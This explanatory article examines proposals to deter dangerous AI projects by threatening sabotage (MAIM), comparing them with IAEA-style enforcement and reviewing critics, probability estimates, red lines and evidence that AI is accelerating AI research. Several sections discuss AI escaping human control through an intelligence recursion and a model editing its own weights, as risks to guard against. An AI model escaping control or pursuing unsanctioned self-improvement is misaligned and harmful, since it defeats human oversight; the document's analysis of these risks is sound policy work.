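# Deterring dangerous AI projects by threat of sabotage instead of institutional enforcement

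## How an AI agreement could be enforced, and what a sabotage threat would replace

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is a proposed way for states to keep one another from building AI systems that could give one state lasting dominance or escape human control. A government that adopted it would make clear to its rivals that it would disrupt any such project through covert interference, cyberattack or, as a last resort, military force, without waiting for an international body's permission. The best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), dates from March 2025.

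The more familiar way to restrain a dangerous technology is through an institution. States sign an agreement, inspectors check whether they keep it, and a political body decides what to do about those that don't. Nuclear energy has had such an institution since 1957, and people who want international control of AI usually take it as their model. Much of the case for sabotage threats rests on doubts that a similar institution could ever restrain the United States or China.

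### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report violations to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all IAEA members and to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

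Referral to the Security Council matters because the Board's own penalties are light. The Board can suspend the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and recommend that members suspend the violator's membership rights. These penalties would hardly affect a state that built its programme with its own money and engineers, and would presumably affect a country with its own AI companies and data centres even less.

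The Security Council has stronger powers. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, it must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as a partial or complete break in trade, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Applied to AI, these powers would let the Council forbid all countries from selling chips to a state training a banned system or, in the extreme case, authorize an attack on the data centre.

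*IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) reviewed the eight cases the agency had handled since 1991 and found that none followed the almost automatic steps from inspector to Council that exist on paper. The member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The Board has sometimes declined to refer a state whose violation was clear, and when it reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", the Council did nothing. In 2003 the US government pressed the agency to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran because it would trigger a referral. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and preferred to avoid the word. The Director General took legal advice, learned that the choice was his, and wrote "breaches" instead.

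Findlay's explanation is that the governors represent states, which have their own interests and allegiances, and that the evidence is seldom overwhelming. Governors may also hesitate to refer a case to the Security Council, where one permanent member can block action. These problems aren't specific to uranium, and an AI agency's board would probably behave in much the same way.

The latest referral took fifteen months. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, in a resolution that the UK government (2025) published, but voted to refer the country to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026. By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iran. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reported that this was the first such referral of Iran in twenty years. Diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026) that 23 governors voted in favour, three voted against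 and eight abstained. Two of the three votes against came from Russia and China, which can both veto Security Council resolutions.

### Why the veto matters more for AI

The Council has fifteen members. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement. Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force, has no such rule, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

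The Security Council veto has been a serious problem for nuclear inspections, but not a fatal one. The states in Findlay's eight cases were Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, Syria, Romania, South Korea and Egypt. None has a permanent seat, so each would have needed a permanent member to block action on its behalf. An AI agreement would mostly concern the United States and China, which are both permanent members. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in those two countries, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). If inspectors found a forbidden project in either country, its government could veto the Council's response.

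Referring a violation to the Security Council could still help in some cases. The United States and China might well vote together against a project in a third country. Even after a veto, the inspectors' finding would stand, and other states could act on it themselves, for instance by withholding chip-making equipment. The General Assembly could also discuss the case, though it can only make recommendations. But the Council could not coerce the United States or China, the two states whose projects matter most.

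### No AI agency has these powers

As of December 2026, no international body can inspect AI developers, rule that a state has broken an agreement and refer it to the Security Council. The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, but Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the arrangement "mostly powerless". One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence and publishes reports but sets no rules and enforces no standards (The Next Web, 2026). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of governments that first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Stack (2026) reported that another conference in May 2027 will aim to move towards international regulation, but that the UN would have very little direct power to enforce whatever emerged.

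China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives its purpose as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and does not mention inspectors or penalties. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Eight more countries soon joined, but the members come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, so the United States is not among them.

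The existing arms-control agencies cannot easily fill the gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has studied how AI could make chemical weapons easier to design, but as Tech Policy Press pointed out, it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its safety tests for outside review. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments to start building a new agency at the Geneva meetings. Three months later, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, judged an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

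### The sabotage alternative

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* as a way round these difficulties. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control, but would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect the dangerous step to be an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a large population of AIs designs its successors. As an example, they describe making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of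 AI development would fit into one year. At that rate, the fifteen months between the Board's finding on Iran and its referral would cover more than twelve years of progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals who see such a project coming will try to stop it before it finishes. They will spy on it, then covertly degrade it, then attack it openly with cyberweapons, and if all that fails they may strike the data centres. Sabotage here means anything from covert interference to a military strike, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "maiming". A government that expects sabotage has reason not to start the project. They present MAIM partly as a description, since they think the superpowers are already in this position, and partly as advice on how to keep it stable. In their view, it needs no "lengthy treaty negotiations", only a shared recognition of the situation. They do want inspections,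 and they think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them.

### How deterrence works

Deterring someone means preventing an act by making its expected consequences unattractive. Strategists generally regard this as easier than compelling someone to stop what they are already doing. Companies are already pursuing superintelligence, so a threat meant to deter states from taking a final step could easily become a demand to halt work in progress.

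In the simplest textbook model, a state refrains from an act when *p* × *C* > *q* × *B*, where *B* is what the state would gain from the act, *q* is the act's chance of succeeding, *C* is the harm the other side threatens, and *p* is the state's estimate of the chance that the other side will carry out the threat. Deterrence by punishment raises *p* × *C* by threatening harm beyond making the act fail, while deterrence by denial lowers *q* by making the act likely to fail.

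Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between threatening punishment and threatening sabotage. Suppose a government values AI dominance at 100 and gives its project an even chance of success, for an expected gain of 50. If it is 90 per cent sure that a rival will carry out a threat of punishment, the punishment must inflict a loss of more than about 56 to deter it. If it is only 20 per cent sure, the loss must exceed 250. Now suppose the rival threatens only to wreck the project, and that sabotage always works when tried. At 90 per cent, the expected gain drops from 50 to 5, and the project is hardly worth pursuing. At 20 per cent, the expected gain is still 40, and the government will probably go ahead.

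Both kinds of threat therefore depend on credibility, the target's belief that the other side can and will carry out its threat. The target must also believe that restraint will spare it, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back. A red line is an act that a state has said or implied it will respond to, in this case with sabotage. One purpose of a red line is to show rivals what they must avoid doing to be spared.

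Carrying out a MAIM threat would usually mean a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining power later, rather than a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an imminent one. This distinction has a long history in the law of war and is relevant to whether anyone could lawfully carry out such a threat.

The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each superpower had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. The arrangement depended on both sides remaining vulnerable, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. MAD deters purely by punishment, because retaliation would come too late to save the victim of the first strike. MAIM relies mainly on denial. The saboteur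 has to act before the project succeeds, and so has to recognise in time what the project is, which is harder than recognising a nuclear attack.

### Five jobs for any enforcement system

Whether states rely on an agency or on threats, someone has to define the forbidden act, detect it, make a credible threat to respond, decide who may carry out the response, and carry it out. Without an agency, all of this work falls to national governments, above all to their intelligence services and armed forces.

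The largest change is in who can decide to act. Under the Charter, nine members of the Council must agree and no permanent member may object, so the likely error is to do nothing about a real violation. Under MAIM, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if any one capable rival considers it an unacceptable risk. The likely error is then an attack on a project that threatened nobody, because one government's mistaken or self-serving judgement would be enough to cause it.

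| Job | Institutional route | Sabotage threats |
|---|---|---|
| Define the forbidden act | States negotiate a treaty; the agency's board interprets it | Each state sets its own red lines, openly or by implication |
| Detect it | Inspectors with a right of access | Intelligence services, helped by any inspections that rivals accept |
| Threaten credibly | The Security Council, with the prospect of sanctions or force | Each rival, with its known ability and will to sabotage |
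| Act | UN members carry out the Council's measures | The rival's own hackers, agents or armed forces |
| Decide who may act | The Council, by nine votes and without a veto | Each state for itself |

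## Why rival states might threaten to sabotage AI projects

A government that threatened to sabotage a rival superpower's AI projects would have to spy on the rival, prepare attacks on its companies and accept some risk of war. It would do so only if it feared the projects more than the consequences of attacking them. The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to show that superintelligence would make every capable state this afraid, whatever the rival intended.

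### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a dilemma about any state that races towards superintelligence. In steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. The state will either lose control of its superintelligence or keep control of it.
2. If it loses control, the AI threatens the survival of every other state.
3. If it keeps control, it can dominate every other state.
4. Rivals therefore face a threat to their survival either way, and will disable the project before it succeeds.
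5. They are able to do so, because frontier AI depends on large and vulnerable data centres.
6. Every state can foresee this, so each holds back.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even if Russia believed the promise, it would still have to worry that the Americans would lose control of it. America's own allies would have the same worry.

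Hendrycks and Khoja use "domination" to mean more than a large military advantage. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it might develop better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. It could also keep inventing new weapons faster than any other state, which they consider more important than any single weapon. It might eventually be able to attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation.

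States that are far behind in AI may have the most reason to act. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies this point to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first. Unlike China, Russia probably can't hope to catch up with the United States, only to stop it from obtaining superintelligence.

Steps 3 and 4 are the most doubtful. Superintelligence might not let one nuclear power dominate another. Even a state that feared for its survival might not choose sabotage, since sabotage could itself start a nuclear war.

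### The strategies that MAIM is meant to replace

Hendrycks and colleagues considered and rejected three other strategies. Under a hands-off policy, the government would leave AI developers alone, let them sell advanced chips to anyone and let them publish their most capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this would help terrorists and hostile states acquire AI that can hack infrastructure or design viruses. Their own strategy therefore combines deterrence with controls on the spread of chips and models, and with investment to keep the United States competitive.

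Under a voluntary moratorium, states would pause AI development, either immediately or when tests reveal a dangerous capability such as hacking. But armed forces want many of these capabilities. And if neither side could verify that the other had paused, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

The remaining strategy is to race for a monopoly. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a government programme to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such a programme would provoke an attack, although it was supposed to make one impossible. Satellites could spot the site, and China would have strong reason to strike before the project finished.

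MAIM's proponents object to a moratorium because it depends on promises that nobody can yet verify. They think MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations because it relies on spies, hackers and missiles that the major powers already have. Hendrycks and Khoja later qualified this, saying that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

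Sabotage threats rely on a willingness to use force rather than on trust, but like a moratorium, they require good information about what a rival is doing. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping a promise to pause may also be unable to tell when to attack.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, have criticized the comparison with MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they list seven features that made nuclear retaliation dependable. For instance, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can tell who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI sabotage shares any of the seven to the same degree.

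Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A saboteur acts before the danger has fully developed, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The expectation of sabotage can also deter a target that could never identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja see American action against Iran's nuclear programme as the closer parallel.

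This answers the points about retaliation, but attribution still matters because Hendrycks and Khoja want mild sabotage to serve as a warning that a project has gone too far. If the project's engineers mistake the sabotage for a software fault, nobody receives the warning.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the US research organisation RAND, makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because both sides would have to stay ready to strike first.

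Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect this standoff to last as long as MAD has. They hope it can for some years prevent dangerous projects and wars over them, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM can be read as a prediction that states will threaten or carry out sabotage, and that this will restrain AI development. It can also be read as a recommendation that governments should want this to happen and should keep their AI projects vulnerable enough for the threat to work. Someone could easily accept one claim and reject the other. For example, a pessimist might expect sabotage but think it would end in a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the original paper made, and a reader who defended the paper in the comments agreed that it could have been clearer.

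Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Hendrycks and colleagues think it most likely among those who have written on the subject, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND think it least likely.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put numbers on it. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads in AI and that China is the saboteur, and he gave his credence (his subjective probability) in each of three premises:

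1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 per cent. Disempowerment means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power.
2. If so, China will sabotage US projects, delaying American AI development by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60 per cent.

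Delaney defends the second premise mainly on the grounds that states will take great risks to protect their sovereignty, and that few promises the United States made beforehand would bind it once it was dominant. But China would fear American retaliation, especially for an attack on US soil. He defends the third premise because he thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But American hawks might regard a settlement as surrender, or the government might think China was bluffing.

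Multiplying the credences gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about one chance in four that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months.

The result is quite sensitive to each figure. Halving the first credence to 35 per cent would give about 13 per cent. Keeping Delaney's other figures but raising the second, on China's nerve, to 90 per cent would give 38 per cent.

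Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, though he also observes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The premises' probabilities can be multiplied even if they aren't independent, as long as each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. But that assumption is easy to forget, and forgetting it can change the answer.

Suppose that China can tell whether the American government is cautious or belligerent, and that each is equally likely. If the government is cautious, China attacks with a probability of 90 per cent, and the Americans back down after an attack with a probability of 90 per cent. If it is belligerent, both probabilities are 30 per cent. Each probability averages 60 per cent, as in Delaney's estimate. But the two premises are both true 45 per cent of the time, rather than the 36 per cent given by multiplying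 the averages, because China mostly attacks when it expects the Americans to back down. With the first premise at 70 per cent, the overall probability rises from 25 to about 32 per cent.

If superintelligence would let the United States disempower China, an American government might accept a greater risk of war to build it. The first premise, if true, would then make the third less likely.

Delaney's figure of 25 per cent is best read as a rough estimate of how likely China is to attack and win a concession. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two premises alone put the chance of such a delay at 42 per cent. The third adds that the United States gives way, which presumably makes the delay last. The chance that the threat restrains the United States in one way or another could be higher than 25 per cent, because China would never have to carry out a perfectly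 effective threat. If the United States held back from the start, the second premise would be false, because no attack would have delayed anything, but MAIM would have worked as intended.

### Whether superintelligence would bring domination

The first premise has drawn the most detailed criticism. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence.

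Until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy them without winning a battle. This is why North Korea, with 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that AI-driven economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Conquest would require either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

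A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per warhead, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

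Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Nuclear powers could overwhelm it with missiles that change course unpredictably, or bypass it by smuggling bombs into the other country. He points out that Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of generals or leaders would defeat these precautions, but considers such an AI fanciful.

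This is a strong argument against conquest, but Delaney's premise doesn't require conquest. North Korea is hard to invade, but it is not a great power. Chinese leaders might regard a similar position, protected by their missiles but far behind in everything else, as the disempowerment they feared. Fearon's argument also doesn't address the other half of the dilemma, that an AI might escape human control. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, but such an AI might not care about any city. Fearon says he has no considered view on threats from AI systems acting on their own.

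Other critics doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was then only about six months behind the United States, and thought it could probably steal American models if it wanted to. Karl Mueller, another RAND political scientist, suggests in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let the Americans build the technology first, copy it through espionage and try to make better use of it. A government with that plan would have little reason to sabotage the research it hoped to copy. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there may never be a moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

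Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. If progress sped up tenfold, an example Hendrycks and colleagues use, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. Stealing the leader's models might not close the gap because, as Delaney notes, China has less computing power to run them. But this argument depends on how much a recursion would accelerate progress. If new weapons still took years to test and manufacture, as Mazarr expects, a follower could have time to respond even to a large lead in AI itself.

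Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than the facts do. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike could attack, even if such a strike is impossible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the dangers of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

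Chinese leaders' beliefs are hard to establish. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They treat the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI as about having the most capable model. There is some evidence, however, that Chinese strategists would treat a breakthrough by a private American company as a gain for the US government. Patell and Guest cite research on the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

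Mistaken beliefs could therefore undermine MAIM. A state might attack a harmless project because it wrongly fears domination, or leave a dangerous one alone out of complacency. If the governments concerned believed Fearon's argument, they would be less likely to sabotage a project, even if the argument were wrong.

### Coercion or self-defence

In a March 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this description and reject it. They argue that the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance, which other states could consider an act of war, and that threatening to stop such an attempt is self-defence because it preserves a balance of power.

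The two descriptions are compatible, because coercion means using threats to change what someone else does, and a state can do that to defend itself. The two sides disagree about whether building superintelligence harms other countries enough to justify a threat of force. If the project would let its owner destroy or rule its rivals, a threat to disrupt it seems proportionate. If Fearon and Mazarr are right that no project will give a country that power, the same threat is an attempt to bully another country into giving up a lawful and profitable industry.

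The critics Wildeford and Delaney point out that people regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, but firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as security officials come to understand the technology, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how norms develop, but that wouldn't show that people should accept sabotage.

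Both sides can claim self-defence. The United States could say that it must build superintelligence first to protect itself from China, and that Chinese sabotage would be the aggression. The argument for sabotage is more persuasive when the danger is loss of control, because a state can then object to a rival's project as reckless without guessing whether the rival wants to dominate it. Even a persuasive claim of self-defence may not be valid under international law.

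### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four paths the world could take. In one, called "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI capabilities low by interfering with one another's projects or threatening to. Barnett and Scher think this might be the default, though they are very unsure how likely or stable it would be.

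Their other three paths roughly correspond to the strategies that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. "Light-Touch" continues today's limited regulation of private companies, and in a "US National Project" the American government races for control of advanced AI. "Off Switch and Halt" differs from a voluntary moratorium because countries first build the technical and legal means to monitor AI development and enforce a stop. Barnett and Scher used their own judgement to rate the risks of each path, including lock-in, where harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

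| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, threats of sabotage are safer than a race for monopoly, mainly because they slow AI down, but they carry just as high a risk of war. They also don't remove the danger of losing control, because the United States and China might still rush towards superintelligence for economic growth even if they stopped fearing domination by each other.

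The regime is stable only if states can detect and stop a forbidden project within the breakout time, the time between crossing a red line and gaining an irreversible advantage. If detection takes three months and sabotage another two, a project that needs only four months will succeed. States could improve their chances by agreeing to more monitoring, or by dismantling data centres and chip factories to lengthen the breakout time. Barnett and Scher note that a regime with enough of these changes would closely resemble their Off Switch.

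The regime would also require AI companies to protect their models well enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing them, yet leave them exposed enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt the work. After each successful attack, the victim would probably fix the vulnerability that the attackers had used. Barnett and Scher worry that states could eventually run out of ways to sabotage one another, which would cause the regime to collapse.

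## What would trigger sabotage, and whether rivals could see it

A government that threatens to sabotage AI projects must decide which projects it would attack, tell its rivals, and find out when a rival has started one. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting the thresholds for an attack and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no purely technical solution and need constant attention.

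### An intelligence recursion as the red line

The main candidate for a red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks described in a post on X as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected it to take months, and thought rivals could notice and sabotage it in that time. David Abecassis quotes the post in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

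Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that ran a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, so the line targets a serious danger. The line also leaves most of the AI industry unrestricted. Companies may sell chatbots and coding tools, and their researchers may use AI as much as they like, as long as people still take part in the research.

A state could instead threaten sabotage when an AI reaches a certain level of capability. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. But companies may already have passed such a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI rated two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and released both.

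### Three conditions for a red line

Abecassis draws up a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.

His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China can't invade the island without a large-scale attack, other countries would certainly notice one, and nobody needs a definition of what counts as one. An intelligence recursion meets all three conditions less well.

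A state might build a dangerous AI without ever fully automating its research. Abecassis compares this with salami slicing, in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response individually. AI research suits this tactic because each new model can take over a little more of the work. Suppose research consists of sequential steps, and AI does nine-tenths of the work almost instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then runs ten times as fast, which is the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of a recursion. But people still do a tenth of the work, so the project hasn't reached the threshold of full automation.

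Monitoring is difficult because AI tends to improve at many things at once. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a single task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign government has to make the same prediction with much less information.

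Models can also improve considerably after training. Engineers may put a finished model in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a procedure to follow. A survey of self-improving AI on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) describes a harness called ELITE that raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The underlying model stayed the same, so a spy could not have detected this gain from the original training run.

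In another experiment in the survey, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse, so this is a long way from a recursion. But a government that watched only for large training runs could miss such work.

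The line is also hard to communicate, because experts divide the path to full automation in different ways. Thirty-five Chinese researchers describe five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). If Washington warned Beijing against "recursion", Chinese officials might not know which level it meant.

Even if a line is clear and visible, rivals might see it crossed too late to act. Abecassis calls the start of a recursion the last possible moment to react, because the breakout time could be extremely short. An AI that writes ordinary software one month might soon afterwards produce a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. *When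 AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarizes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far the automation of research could go.

### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence on the current speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

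METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. METR's central figure is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the whole exercise, calling the report commissioned and noting that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR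 took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if progress really has doubled, the researchers' own work on software must be going roughly two to three times as fast. This is because a model's capabilities depend both on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the software, and AI mainly speeds up the software work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

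Better software in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, which gives

*r* ∝ √(*L* × *C*),

where *r* is the rate of software progress, *L* is labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. If *C* grows no faster than before, doubling *r* takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a figure of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

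The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a recursion would speed up software improvement. The 10,000 fast copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' example would equal a million human researchers. A company with 2,000 researchers would then have about 500 times as much labour as before, and its software would improve about 22 times as fast. The real figure would be lower, since improvements would become harder to find. The change would still be far larger than any Anthropic has seen so far, so a red line at recursion does mark something important, but a company could reach it by adding copies a few at a time.

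No company is publicly known to have reached full automation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of code changes involved very little human interaction.

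By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the leading companies were still within the permitted limit in late 2026, but they were also getting much of what makes a recursion alarming. Whether people remain involved in the research matters less as AI speeds up the work they direct.

Anthropic's own threshold depends on the speed of progress instead of autonomy. The company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause. A red line like this would catch salami slicing, because it wouldn't depend on how many people remained involved. But someone would have to measure the speed, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well below and well above the threshold.

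Even people with unusual access disagree about which thresholds Anthropic has crossed. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have to answer these questions without interviews or internal data, and might then have to decide whether to attack.

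### Whether ambiguity also deters

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example of a threshold from which rivals would learn nothing. Governments could start with a rough line and make it clearer through regular talks.

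A vague line helps prevent salami slicing, because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is has to keep some distance from it rather than work right up to it.

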